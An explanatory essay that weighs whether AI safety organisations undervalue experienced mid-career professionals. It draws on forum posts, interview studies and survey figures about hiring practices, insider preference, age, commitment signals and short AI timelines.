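# Does the AI safety community undervalue experienced mid-career professionals?

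## How AI safety organisations hire, and what the complaint is

AI safety is the field that works to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including on a global scale. It includes non-profit research groups, policy institutes, government bodies, training programmes and some teams inside AI companies. Many of these organisations say they cannot find enough senior people. Meanwhile, many professionals with roughly ten or more years of work mostly outside the field say they apply to these organisations without success. Critics conclude that the field undervalues experience. Defenders reply that years of work elsewhere matter less than commitment to the mission and knowledge of AI safety.

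### A small field with student roots

The number of people working full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to more than a thousand by 2025, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. So hardly anyone can have ten years' experience in AI safety. A field this new can get experienced managers either by waiting for its young staff to gain experience or by hiring people who learned to manage elsewhere.

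Much of the field grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find and do whatever helps others most. Students played a large part. MATS, now a leading research fellowship, began as a side project of Stanford students. In 2023 Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), the largest funder of AI safety work, asked 329 people what had most shaped their careers. Asya Bergal, who makes grants there, reports the results in *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. A quarter of respondents named a university group among their top four influences, a fifth named 80,000 Hours, and 12% named EA's conferences. Coefficient Giving had chosen people who already worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, some of them early in their careers, so these shares do not describe everyone in AI safety, but the student route was clearly common.

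One career Bergal describes shows how the route can work. A college student named Max went to a small retreat about catastrophic risks, where another guest offered him a teaching post at a machine-learning boot camp. He expected to stay three days but stayed six weeks. The boot camp led to an internship at Redwood Research, a technical safety organisation, for which he took a semester off. During the internship he got to know someone who offered him a job by the time he graduated, and the account doesn't mention him answering a job advertisement at any stage.

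### From referral to work trial

AI safety organisations hire through closed or open rounds. In a closed round, they consider only people whom their staff already know or a contact has recommended. In an open round, they advertise the post, often on the 80,000 Hours job board. In *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)*, gergo (2025), who blogs about building the field, writes that organisations use closed rounds because open ones take up staff time, and because managers in such a small community may believe their own network already contains most of the eligible people. But gergo thinks the community relies too heavily on these connections.

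An open round starts with a written application, usually a CV and some essay questions. *New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?*, based on mid-2026 interviews with career changers and people who hire, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. Reviewers reportedly spend between 30 seconds and about five minutes on each candidate. Language models have also made written applications a weaker filter. Interviewees in an earlier round by the same team, for *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, said that a large number of applications no longer indicates real interest, and that good prose no longer shows whether an applicant can think clearly.

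Candidates who get through usually take a work test, a timed and often paid sample of the job. The employers interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* came close to agreeing that this was the best signal for operations posts, though they disagreed about nearly everything else. Candidates also have several interviews, either after the test or between stages. Some organisations finish with a work trial, where the candidate joins the team for a day, a week or longer. gergo describes an established organisation that flew its last two candidates in for a week to judge both their skills and how they got on with the staff.

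Hiring can take a long time. One senior professional quoted in *New talent is coming to AI safety* went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team, including two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with the leadership and a work trial. This is only one account, and the usual process may well be shorter. According to gergo, employers are cautious because they dread having to dismiss someone, since funders pay attention to how an organisation treats its people and may take a dismissal as a warning sign.

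Estimates of how much hiring bypasses open competition are guesses. gergo "wouldn't be surprised" if organisations filled as many as 30–50% of paid roles outside traditional open rounds. That range includes closed rounds, volunteers who become employees, small contracts that grow into jobs, and people who raise money for their own projects. Conor Barnes, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, shared the impression but thought it depended heavily on seniority. He guessed that over 80% of senior hires happen without a public posting, compared with about 20% of junior ones. Neither estimate is based on a count, but the two are compatible if somewhere between a sixth and a half of all roles are senior.

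The interviews for *AI safety is maturing* support this. Four participants said outright that personal connections were their most common hiring channel, and all but one of the others implied it. The sample was only seven conversations and one written reply, mostly from governance and field-building organisations, with little from technical research.

If Barnes is roughly right, an experienced professional who relies on job boards sees about a fifth of the senior openings. Senior people in other fields also find work through contacts. Peter Drotos, who comes from the hardware industry and has spent two years trying to change fields, wrote under gergo's post that headhunters in hardware approach experienced people every week. But the contacts someone makes over twenty years in hardware seldom lead to an AI safety employer, so that person has to build a new network from scratch in mid-career.

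### Value alignment, context and culture fit

Besides skill, recruiters look for three qualities that are easy to confuse. Value alignment is how far a candidate shares the organisation's goals and its concern about AI risk, and is unrelated to the technical problem of aligning AI systems. Context is knowledge of the field's ideas, organisations, people and disagreements. Culture fit is how comfortably the candidate would work within the organisation's habits and norms.

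For example, a hospital operations director with twenty years' experience might have high value alignment but lack context. She might have followed the debate about AI for a year, believe that the technology could end in catastrophe, and be willing to take a large pay cut to help prevent that. But in the interview, she might be unable to say how one safety institute's work differs from another's, and might never have heard the term "takeoff speed", which means how quickly AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Her culture fit would still be unknown, because many AI safety organisations expect staff to explain their reasoning in full and care little for conventional office manners, and she might enjoy that or hate it.

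Something similar happened to a real applicant whom gergo describes, a highly skilled newcomer who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy rejected the applicant in the first round, and the applicant could not see why. After attending EA Global, the movement's main conference series, the applicant told gergo, "Oh, I get it now." The long list of things gergo would have sent beforehand includes concepts such as longtermism and expected value, half a dozen or more books, the names of the field's leading thinkers and opponents, and the history of its uneasy relationship with EA.

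Employers tend to blur the three qualities. gergo lists fit with the organisation's culture among the questions managers ask about value alignment. *AI safety is maturing* suggests that some managers may mistake ignorance of the field for lack of concern about it, in which case the hospital director would be marked down for both. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small safety and governance group, tries to separate knowledge from concern. He wants people who have thought seriously about AI risk and believe that powerful AI may arrive fairly soon. He does not mind if they have never heard the term "moral patienthood", provided they can easily grasp the idea that a being's interests count morally. He warned job seekers that he might be in a minority.

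BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* also puts context first, naming the lack of it as the biggest barrier for capable newcomers. BlueDot runs introductory courses and recommends one of them as the solution, so it has some stake in that conclusion. But much like Kristoffersson, it reports that employers look for candidates who can explain in their own terms why the work matters.

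### How young the community is

The best age figures are for EA, which overlaps with AI safety staff but is a different group. The roughly 2,000 respondents to the 2024 EA Survey had a median age of 31, up from 25 in 2014, and a mean age of 32.4. Half had first got involved by the age of 24, though the age of newcomers has risen over time. Nobody knows how well the survey represents the movement, because there is no full list of members and the less committed probably respond less often.

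Bar (2025), in *Where Are the Older People in Our Movement?*, put the average age at the February 2025 EA Global in the San Francisco Bay Area in the mid-20s. A commenter replied that the event's feedback survey gave a mean of 30 and a median of 29, and said that people consistently underestimate the crowd's age. David Moss, who works on the EA Survey, added its latest mean, 32.4 (mistyped as 22.4 in his comment). He also doubted the usual explanation that EA skews young because of outreach such as university groups, since such outreach accounts for only a small minority of recruits and most people first hear of EA in ways open to any age. This does not contradict the Coefficient Giving results, because people may first hear of EA through one source and have their careers shaped by another.

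The evidence for AI safety itself is thinner. About 125 technical alignment researchers answered a questionnaire posted on the EA Forum and the related site LessWrong in 2024, and most of them were under 30. People who answer forum posts may be more junior than their colleagues, so researchers overall may be older than this suggests. One participant in *AI safety is maturing* said their colleagues were on average much younger than in any other sector they had worked in. 80,000 Hours describes a field with many early-career people and "few seasoned managers". None of these sources measures how many years staff had worked elsewhere before they joined, which is the most relevant information for the dispute.

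### The complaint, and the three claims inside it

The complaint was first made about effective altruism (EA). In December 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports the movement's groups and events, published a plan to recruit mainly through student groups (CEA 2020). A month later it stressed that the plan described its own focus and was not a prescription for the whole movement (CEA 2021). On the EA Forum, *We need 40,000h or maybe even 20,000h* called for a mid-career counterpart to 80,000 Hours, which is named after the length of a working life. High Impact Professionals, a group that works with people already in careers, replied that such people were hard to place because their skills are often very specific and many cannot move house or accept a low salary. The argument intensified after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, which cost EA one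 of its main sources of money. *EA needs Life-Veterans and "Less Smart" people* blamed the movement's failure to vet its donor on inexperience. In the comments the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, then 57, attacked a common argument for recruiting young people, that a recruit aged 20 offers fifty years of work and a recruit aged 60 only ten. He said that the 20-year-old may leave after two years, while someone who changes course at 60 will probably stay.

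By 2025 the argument had moved from who joins the movement to who gets hired. At conferences, gergo had met dozens of professionals who had taken a course, decided to change career, applied for highly selective jobs and heard nothing useful back. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* refers to "countless stories" of the same kind. In June 2026, *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* drew replies from people whose attempts had gone much the same way. In this field, a generalist is anyone in a non-research role such as operations, programme management or communications, and employers themselves describe senior generalists as scarce.

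The complaint that the community "undervalues" experienced professionals combines three claims: that the community is young, that its organisations prefer insiders, and that they misjudge what experienced outsiders would contribute. The age figures are evidence only about the first, and a workforce can be young without any bias in hiring. If one applicant in ten is over 45 and so is one hire in ten, the staff will be young even though employers have treated both age groups alike. Older people may apply less often. Commenters under Bar's post suggested possible reasons, including children to support, the need to save for retirement, and reluctance to take direction from much younger people.

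A preference for insiders is also different from a preference for the young. A closed hiring round excludes unknown candidates of any age, and it lets in a 50-year-old whom the staff already know. Patrick Gruban, who discovered EA at 40 and first applied for jobs in its organisations in his late 40s, said in reply to gergo's post that he could not relate to Miller's complaint of frequent ageism. But he had noted under Bar's post a month earlier that some organisations look for proof of commitment in volunteering, conferences and retreats, which are hard to fit around a family. Looking for such proof can disadvantage older candidates even when age is not a criterion.

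Even a strong preference for insiders may be sound judgement. If the hospital director would need a year to become useful and a younger insider could start at once, an employer who picks the insider hasn't misjudged either candidate. To establish misjudgement, critics would have to show that rejected outsiders would have done the job better than the people hired. Age figures and estimates of unadvertised hiring can't show this, because they describe who got the job, not how well anyone else would have done it.

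## The case that experienced people are undervalued

Employers almost never find out how a rejected candidate would have done, so critics have to argue indirectly, by pointing to faults in the hiring process that would lead employers to misjudge people. They say employers misread experience gained outside the field and demand proof of commitment that people with families struggle to give. Some also say employers stereotype older people and certain professions.

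### Experience that employers cannot read

*New talent is coming to AI safety*, the interview study from mid-2026, provides most of the detailed testimony. It is based on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders of organisations and people who work in recruitment or job matching. The professionals had worked for an average of 15 years, in areas such as law, government, healthcare and technology. Thirteen people described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had made.

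The study's main explanation is that the two sides use different signals. Five of the seven interviewees on the hiring side described questions about values that in practice tested familiarity with the community: which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had completed and how well they knew the vocabulary. A hospital operations director who began reading about AI last year would do badly on such questions even if she were deeply worried about the subject. This description is stronger evidence than the same complaint from a rejected applicant because it comes from people involved in hiring.

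Three organisations also said they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. One person who matches candidates to jobs was told to screen for taste, judgement and a unique online presence, but nobody had defined these.

Nine candidates did not know which signals employers valued. One kept rewriting their work history depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about alignment or competence. Another, with a decade of experience in product development, heard that they should show initiative by building something, but could not find out what kind of project would impress employers. They also wondered whether people driven enough to build a product alone would want a job.

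Some employers may judge a candidate's skills accurately and still have no use for them. A professional with about fifteen years in digital products said that organisations could not think of a way to use those skills. A ten-person research group may not need a product manager. The organisations may instead have failed to imagine a use for one, and a few interviewees said that the field had yet to recognise product management as a separate function.

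Eight accounts described interviewers who were still learning to assess the kind of work they were hiring for. Many organisations began as research groups and have only recently started to recruit for operations or communications, so their interviewers may never have done those jobs. Some interviewers were early in their own careers, and some relied heavily on questions written by AI. One organisation advertised a role centred on one set of skills, then gave candidates a work test that focused on another. Work tests should help outsiders because they measure ability rather than connections, but only if they test the skills the job requires.

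Rejected candidates seldom learn enough to correct a misunderstanding. Seven interviewees raised the lack of feedback, and candidates often could not tell whether they lacked a skill or had described it badly. Denis, a senior professional who has both applied for jobs in EA and hired people, had a much better experience. One of his first interviewers turned him down after an hour, but explained which skills he was missing, arranged another call about where he might be useful and introduced him to contacts. Denis called this the norm in EA. gergo replied that it happens in only a minority of cases, and that people rejected early usually get an email saying that individual feedback is not possible. Both may be right if candidates who reach an interview get better feedback, but a candidate whose CV confused the employer will probably not get that far.

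### The price of caution

Seven of the career changers thought employers were too cautious. Some had dealt with employers who explicitly preferred leaving a post empty to risking the wrong person, and found this odd in a field that takes large risks with its grants. The candidate who went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team said that a more senior position in another industry would have required less. Another spent weeks on applications and work tests, then found that the final interviewer did not know what they had submitted.

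The study includes a rough estimate of the time applicants spend, based on illustrative numbers. If 500 people each spend four hours applying for one post, they spend 2,000 hours in total, all but four of them spent by people who don't get the job. Even if 90% of the applications are machine-written and take almost no effort, the other 50 take about 200 hours, or five working weeks. The estimate leaves out later stages of the hiring process.

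Critics say that employers consider the harm a bad hire can do but overlook the harm of leaving a post unfilled. A commenter who had worked in regulated finance wrote that firms there accept that some hires will be bad and worry more about unfilled posts. One interviewee said that in the best hiring processes they had seen at large technology companies, the first candidate to meet every requirement got an offer. Denis, commenting in *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, suggested taking on someone reasonably good for a three-month trial instead of spending three months recruiting.

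Denis's remedy would suit recent graduates, who can risk a three-month trial, better than people with a permanent job and a mortgage, who would have to resign first. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* makes the same objection to research fellowships, which ask established people to give up a job and take a large pay cut for a few months' work with no promise of anything afterwards.

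### Who can afford to prove commitment

Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, decided in late 2025 to move into AI safety. She took an introductory EA course, got careers advice from two organisations and began volunteering. She interviewed users and redesigned the events page for AISafety.com, a directory of resources about the field, and rebranded and rebuilt another group's website. Advisers kept telling her that the field needed her skills. By June 2026 she had spent six months treating her paid work as a side project, and she had promising leads but no paid contract in the field.

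Marais doesn't say how long her career has been, so her account is better evidence about outsiders in general than about people with long experience. But she thought many people with useful skills would give up sooner than she had. She had also heard "whispers of exploitation" of people who may feel obliged to work for nothing because they are frightened about AI.

Much of the advice she received was to write publicly, which she thought was a poor use of time for, say, an operations specialist. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, agreed. He said candidates should show success at the job they want, and that this usually doesn't involve writing, though he admitted that success in generalist roles can be hard to demonstrate.

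Karen Maria Alston, who was attempting a similar move, asked whether the system favors people who can withstand a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most. One of her mentors was leaving the field because she had a family and needed an income. Paul Davidson, another generalist, described months of building credentials and contacts, mostly "on your own time and money", and expected mid- and late-career people to find this harder because they have more responsibilities.

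Employers look for signs of commitment that require sacrifice because easier ones can be faked, but the same sign requires more sacrifice from some people than from others. Suppose an employer hopes to see 300 hours of courses and volunteering. A graduate with no dependants could do that in two months of full-time effort, whereas a parent who can spare six hours a week after work would need almost a year. If both apply after six months, the graduate has finished and the parent has done only about 150 hours. The parent may well have given up more to get that far, but an employer who compares the totals will conclude that the graduate cares more.

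Patrick Gruban, who raised this burden on people with families in a comment on Bar's post, said that his own move had depended on the luxury of a lot of free time. In the interview study, at least three people had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and three others said that they could afford the transition but knew people who could not. Seven had reached a point where continuing no longer felt sustainable. Even a commenter on *A proposed strategy* who thinks commitment filters are underrated conceded that family duties would block some people, however committed they were.

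Marais herself wondered whether some of this selection was reasonable, given that the field depends on a small pool of donors. Someone who can't tolerate six uncertain months may not tolerate an employer whose next grant is in doubt either. But that would justify telling candidates about the risk and letting them decide, not testing them with months of unpaid work.

Another commenter, who works in communications and public affairs, doubted that generalists are scarce. The commenter argued that people would not have to work unpaid for months to get a job if demand were so high, and thought the field sounded more like publishing, where many people compete for few posts. Cathy Bogaart, who has more than twenty years in communications and has worked for AI safety organisations, had not seen a shortage either. She said that if employers were choosing better-qualified people than her, she was happy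 for them. Someone suggested in reply that communications was an unusual case, because the job includes working out how to persuade people from another culture, and that the same hiring process might reject a good software engineer for lacking a skill that engineers rarely need.

### Stereotypes and their replies

A commenter on the interview study had spent more than twenty years in public health, mostly in government. Several people in AI safety had told her that former government employees were a poor fit because they were too rigid and bound by rules. She answered that public health staff constantly have to act on new problems with too little information and money. That description fits AI safety work rather well, and employers who value start-up experience for this reason may overlook similar experience in a civil servant. When Uladzislau Linnik, who co-wrote the study, asked whether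 the remarks concerned a particular kind of role, she said they had come up in general conversation and about specific projects, but never about a specific position. Her account is therefore evidence of a prejudice, though she did not connect it to any rejection. Because the field fills many senior posts through contacts, such a prejudice could still prevent someone from hearing about a job.

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wrote under gergo's post that many young people in EA assume that older people are closed-minded, unable to learn and hard to work with, and that he had often met this attitude. In the earlier discussion of *EA needs Life-Veterans and “Less Smart” people*, he had called EA's ageism fairly common but "perhaps only mild to moderate". He admitted there that his age probably biased him, but added that young people often fail to notice their own ageism.

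Gruban, who had just turned 50, disagreed with Miller. He had needed to learn how a younger community communicates, but he compared this to any change of field and found people receptive to his ideas when he was open to theirs. Karen Singleton, another older participant in EA, said she had never felt judged for her age. But both had found a place in the movement, and people who met more hostility may have left before they could join the conversation.

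Gruban also describes practices that could hurt older applicants without any hostility towards them. He thought timed work trials favoured fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems quickly, over accumulated knowledge. Fluid intelligence tends to decline with age, while accumulated knowledge grows. He had heard experienced people complain that an organisation invited them to take a job and then made them start at the first stage of the application. Others told him that after they were hired, leaders with little leadership experience ignored their expertise.

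gergo, who wants the field to recruit more experienced people, comes closer to supporting Miller. He expects managers filling senior posts to prefer a less experienced insider over an older professional with whom they might have to argue about which AI risks matter most. Managers will assume that older people are harder to persuade, he writes, and he thinks that this is probably true on average. But an average says little about a particular candidate, and an employer could find out how someone responds to a good argument by having one with them in the interview.

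Miller also complains that showing value alignment in EA and AI safety groups means showing left-leaning, atheist and globalist views, none of which follows from concern about AI. If he is right, employers are testing for irrelevant views as well as relevant ones, and this would hurt older applicants more to the extent that they are less likely to hold those views. About 70% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey identified as left-leaning and only 4.5% as right-leaning. As with age, this imbalance does not prove discrimination, since conservatives may be less interested. Gruban agreed that EA leans left but thought AI safety non-profits did so less than other non-profits. It had taken him time to realise that being the only person in a room with different views did not make him unwelcome. Neither he nor Miller described a candidate who missed out on a job because of their politics.

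In June 2026 a commenter on Marais's post said that organisations that wanted "highly skilled generalists" should ask for them in those words, and West asked how a hiring manager could do so. He was wary of putting "senior" in a job title because "in many fields 'senior' is a synonym for 'old'", and he thought the word would put off talented young people and attract untalented old ones. Brittany Miller replied that this hinted at ageism. She had recently attended an online session about generalists where many of the people asking questions believed they had experienced ageism, though she did not say that they were right.

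West answered that he was not reluctant to hire older people and that he himself ticks the box for more than twenty years' experience on conference applications. He wanted a word for skill alone, and "senior" also implies years of formal employment. His explanation is plausible, and the remark isn't evidence of how he treats actual applicants. But readers had some reason to object to a phrase that associated talent with youth and a lack of it with age.

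West also has a practical problem with screening candidates. He said that asking whether they are highly skilled mostly tests their confidence, and that requiring experience of the same task excludes people who could learn it. Asking trusted contacts for names avoids both problems, but he acknowledged that it keeps him from hiring outside his circle. Mark Aiken, another commenter, preferred advertisements that describe the duties precisely. Aiken might apply for a post as an HR manager based on general experience, but not if the advertisement asked for a specialist in employment law across several countries. On this view, some of the unsuitable older applicants West feared would be capable people responding to a vague advertisement.

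### Strong applicants who lose, and strong CVs that mislead

Some evidence from the interviews also supports employers. When 670 people apply for one post, nearly all of them must be rejected, and one hiring manager routinely found at least 20 candidates in a round who seemed ready to advance at once. If all 20 could do the job, 19 good people will fail to get it even when the employer chooses perfectly. Each of them may reasonably feel that the organisation ignored their experience, and without feedback they can't tell whether it misjudged them or just had too many good candidates.

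Some experienced candidates performed poorly. One organisation found that candidates with impressive backgrounds in operations were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials. Another candidate, whose background seemed a less obvious match, did very well because they set priorities, worked thoroughly and used their own judgement. A recruiter met applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs. These are a few cases from unnamed organisations, and a badly designed trial could produce the same results, but they give employers a reason to distrust an impressive CV.

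The study's sample probably makes the obstacles look more common than they are. Linnik and his co-author were trying to enter AI safety and were developing a project to help people like them. Most of the career changers came to them through their earlier article on failures in hiring generalists, which people with bad experiences had more reason to answer. They also did not separate those who had found work in the field from those still looking. Nine candidates said they did not know which signals counted, but because the interviews were conversations, the other nine may not have known either.

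Even so, the obstacles are real. People on the hiring side confirmed that they ask about community familiarity and struggle with outside credentials, so this evidence does not depend on disappointed applicants. But the study did not follow the people who got the jobs, and employers can run a hiring process that is slow, opaque and unfair to parents and still hire someone at least as good as the candidates they reject.

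## The case for preferring commitment and knowledge of the field

Defenders of current hiring, who seldom call experience worthless, argue that many AI safety jobs need judgement an outsider doesn't yet have. They add that an employer who hires someone with little concern about AI risk may regret it long after that person has left. Some also prefer young recruits because they have longer careers ahead of them.

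### Work that depends on context

*AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, an April 2026 post by Topaz and colleagues, divides operations work in two. "Hard ops" includes finance, law and human resources, where they think experienced professionals usually do well without any background in AI safety. "Soft ops" includes programme and talent management. They say professional expertise matters less in these roles than a detailed understanding of the field, because the job includes noticing valuable opportunities that a newcomer would miss.

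The hospital operations director could probably run an institute's payroll within weeks, because payroll works much the same way there as in a hospital. If she ran its research fellowship, she would have to decide which topics and mentors deserved places. She might give half the places to an approach that most researchers had already tried and abandoned, because she would not have learned the field's history in her twenty years in hospitals.

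Zurek (2026) makes a similar argument about fieldbuilding (recruiting, training and connecting people who could work on AI safety) in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on the subject. Someone who advises donors, for example, needs to judge which organisations achieve things that would not otherwise happen. Zurek thinks this requires tacit knowledge that people can't bring from another field or pick up in a reading group.

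Zurek also says that almost no pool of experienced fieldbuilders exists outside AI safety and EA. When a commenter questioned this, Zurek replied that such people exist but have no professional community and rarely have fieldbuilding in their job titles. Another commenter still found the claim astounding. Environmental, labour and religious movements have employed organisers for decades, and the Sierra Club, an American environmental group founded about 130 years ago, has a chapter in every state. This commenter suggested that AI safety might be looking in the wrong places. Zurek's explanation describes a difficulty in finding these people but gives no reason to think they would do the job badly.

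Topaz and colleagues report that, in their experience and that of organisations they know, research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while non-research posts may draw hundreds of applications but often only 0–5 people who meet the core requirements. They do not name the organisations, and the range is an impression from recent hiring rounds. They also had some reason to stress the shortage, because they were announcing the Generator Residency, a training programme for generalists.

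The result also depends heavily on the requirements, which are general competence, strong mission alignment and meaningful AI safety context. According to a footnote, the employers wanted more context than a BlueDot course provides. Suppose 300 people apply, 60 of them could do the work, and three of those 60 already have the context. Only those three meet the requirements, and the other 57 count as unqualified even if most of them could learn what they lack in a month. The figure is therefore evidence that few competent applicants already know the field, but it counts those who don't as unsuitable, which critics dispute.

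A commenter on the same post, who works on educational programmes, had struggled with hiring from outside the field and found that context mattered a lot. That team found many of its best people by watching which volunteers finished things. Insiders can struggle too. When Uladzislau Linnik and Enisa Ismaili interviewed people at AI safety organisations in 2026, one participant described operations teams whose members had no operations background, approached decisions as researchers would, and needed colleagues to correct their work. Another described researchers who became managers out of duty and had to learn on the job how to lead people. These are a handful of anecdotes on each side, but they suggest that insiders also need time to learn the parts of the job that an experienced outsider already knows.

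### Having to argue about strategy

gergo's prediction that managers filling senior posts will prefer a less experienced insider rests on a question he thinks they ask themselves: how much will they have to argue about strategy because the candidate doesn't "get" some things?

Disagreement about priorities is a serious concern in a team of six. Suppose the new head of programmes thinks that biased recruitment software deserves more attention than the possibility of humans losing control of advanced AI, and the director thinks the opposite. They will disagree about which fellows to admit, which donors to approach and what to publish, and the head of programmes' fifteen years in management won't settle these disagreements. An insider with less experience may get more done because they and the director don't have to keep debating the organisation's purpose.

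The concern is weaker for people who don't set priorities. gergo expects context to matter most in fieldbuilding, broad strategy research, fundraising within the community and management. He expects it to matter less in operations, communications, information security and the more experimental kinds of technical research. LeahC, who commented on his post, introduces lobbyists who have 20 to 40 years' experience to organisations that need help with a policy project. She recommends hiring such people for short or specific assignments, so the employer gets their skill and contacts without giving them control of its strategy.

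But managers can mistake useful disagreement for ignorance. A former regulator who says that nobody could enforce the law an institute is proposing may be right, even if she sounds as if she doesn't understand the urgency. Patrick Gruban, whose own experience as an older newcomer was mostly good, warned in a comment on gergo's post that organisations unaware of their biases sometimes hire people very like their founders or fail to integrate experienced professionals. Employers have good reason to avoid someone who rejects their goals, but they pay senior staff partly to disagree about how to reach those goals.

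### Commitment and what people do after they leave

In April 2025, three people from Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, announced Mechanize, a start-up that aims to help AI replace human workers. In *Chris Leong's Quick takes*, a series of short posts, Leong used this to defend hiring for value alignment. He called it "myopic" to consider only what people do while they work for an employer. He argued that a job also empowers them, for instance by giving them knowledge, so an employer should ask whether it wants to empower a candidate.

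This is a good reason to care about values, but the Mechanize example is a poor argument for preferring insiders. Matthew Barnett, who went from Epoch to Mechanize, had already explained at length on the EA Forum why he thinks faster AI development is probably good. He expects large medical and economic benefits for people alive today, and no predictable long-term harm big enough to outweigh them. He knew the AI risk debate well and had reached a different conclusion, so a test of context would not have kept him out. Leong says in a footnote that he might want to empower someone diligent, honest, wise and responsible even if their views were the opposite of his. A candidate with a long work history and twenty years of former colleagues can offer employers more evidence of those qualities than a graduate can.

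Leong also describes a problem with promotion. An organisation that hires someone who doesn't share its values or understand its strategy may have to limit how far that person can rise, which could make the workplace awkward. He thinks this might be fine for an accountant who is happy to remain one, though another organisation might later hire the accountant for a job that requires more context. Leong admits that he has little management experience, and his argument seems to assume that the accountant will learn little about AI safety on the job. After three years, the employer would know far more about the accountant's judgement and concern than it could have learned in an interview, and could decide about promotion then.

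*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* recommends workshops and grants to help professionals change career. In a comment on it, he defended some of the obstacles that newcomers face. He thinks these obstacles select for really committed people, and doubts that organisers could tell who was committed before a workshop. He cited Chesterton's fence, the principle that you should find out why a barrier exists before you remove it.

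Obstacles can reveal commitment, but experienced people often sacrifice a lot just by taking the job. Suppose a lawyer leaves a $200,000 job for one that pays $90,000. She gives up $110,000 in the first year, probably several times what a graduate gives up by spending a summer on an unpaid project. If employers treat sacrifice as evidence of commitment, they should count hers too. They would need to ask about her circumstances, because someone who has just been made redundant gives up much less. Some managers whom Linnik and Ismaili interviewed already regard anyone willing to accept the field's pay and uncertain prospects as probably committed, and put more weight on professional skill.

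### Hiring young people and waiting

Some employers think they can get the judgement they need by hiring young people who already care about AI risk and letting them gain experience. Zurek quotes an anonymous grantmaker in AI governance who says the choice is usually between an inexperienced but aligned candidate and an experienced outsider. The grantmaker usually prefers the young person because value alignment and agency, meaning the drive to act without instruction, do not depend on experience. The grantmaker adds that experience teaches less in policy than people assume. Advocates seldom learn whether a campaign changed a law, let alone whether the law reduced the risk, and they often disagree about what worked.

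That is a reasonable doubt about an advocate who claims to know which policies work. It applies less to someone who has managed a budget or a failing team, because they usually find out fairly soon whether their decisions were good. Zurek notes that the grantmaker entered grantmaking early in their own career, which may have influenced their view.

In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser (lukeprog, 2026) of Coefficient Giving says that general grantmaking roles often suit people straight out of university. He names four colleagues his team hired at that stage, and says that within 18 months all of them had directed a great deal of money and contributed to strategy. A commenter pointed out that all four had attended Harvard or Oxford. These examples show that some graduates do this work well, but not that experienced candidates would have done worse. Muehlhauser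 also says he can take on only so many early-career people before he needs more experienced managers.

His employer sometimes leaves grantmaking posts empty, although he expects a new grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year. When a post stays empty, he says, the money usually waits another year. Asked in the comments why the organisation didn't hire the runner-up, he said it sometimes does, but has a high bar for overall fit, partly because managers' time is scarce. Another commenter posted what they said was the rejection email for these jobs. More than 1,500 people had applied, and the qualities that had helped candidates stand out included "meaningful prior exposure" to AI safety, biosecurity or a related field. A graduate who had spent three years in a student AI safety group would have had an advantage over a foundation director who had never worked on these subjects.

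The career-length argument that Geoffrey Miller attacked also favours the young. If every working year counts equally, a 20-year-old recruit with fifty years left is worth five times as much as a 60-year-old with ten. Even if neither leaves early, that ratio depends on how long there will be useful work for people to do.

Suppose AI takes over the relevant work after a certain number of years, so each recruit contributes until then or until retirement, whichever comes first. If AI takes over in twenty years, the 20-year-old contributes twenty years and the 60-year-old ten, so the ratio falls from five to two. If it takes over in ten years or less, both contribute the same number of years and the younger recruit's advantage disappears. Learning time then decides who contributes more. Suppose AI takes over in five years, and the 20-year-old needs three years to become a competent manager while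 the 60-year-old needs six months to learn about AI safety. The 20-year-old then has two useful years and the 60-year-old has four and a half, more than twice as many.

Many people in AI safety do expect a short period. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the arrival of AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it. The group's forecast dates moved slightly earlier again in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Managers, fundraisers and lobbyists may remain useful for longer than programmers, but anyone who accepts these forecasts has little reason to choose recruits for what they might do in the 2050s. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups* concludes that fieldbuilding is "on a deadline" and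 advises student groups to prioritize graduate students and professors.

Uncertainty about the date restores some of the advantage of youth. If people are equally likely to have five years left or more than fifty, and they work until 70, a 20-year-old can expect to contribute 27.5 years on average and a 60-year-old 7.5, a ratio of about 3.7. But most experienced professionals are much younger than 60. A 38-year-old with fifteen years' experience has 32 years until 70, so even over a full career the 20-year-old's advantage is only about 1.6 to one.

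Topaz and colleagues think motivated junior people can learn quickly enough to be useful even if less than three years remain. If they can become good managers in six months, they contribute as much as the 60-year-old in the five-year example. Leong, commenting on *A proposed strategy*, accepts that the strongest argument for its approach to recruiting is that AI may soon begin to improve itself rapidly. He thinks recruiting this way would damage the community in the long term for short-term gains, and that people should make that choice consciously.

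Short timelines also mean that teaching outsiders about the field takes up a larger share of the time left. A year of learning is 2% of a fifty-year career but 20% of a five-year period. An employer who expects a five-year timeline and thinks outsiders need a year to learn the field has a good reason to prefer insiders.

### How long an outsider needs to learn

People who have hired or trained newcomers disagree widely about how long it takes to learn enough about the field. *A proposed strategy* suggests that perhaps a week of reading and a weekend workshop could bring professionals to a reasonable level. Linnik and Ismaili's small set of interviews gives a slightly longer estimate. Several participants said that a competent senior professional could learn enough context for most generalist roles in weeks, but that the judgement and contacts needed for senior roles take years or decades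 to develop.

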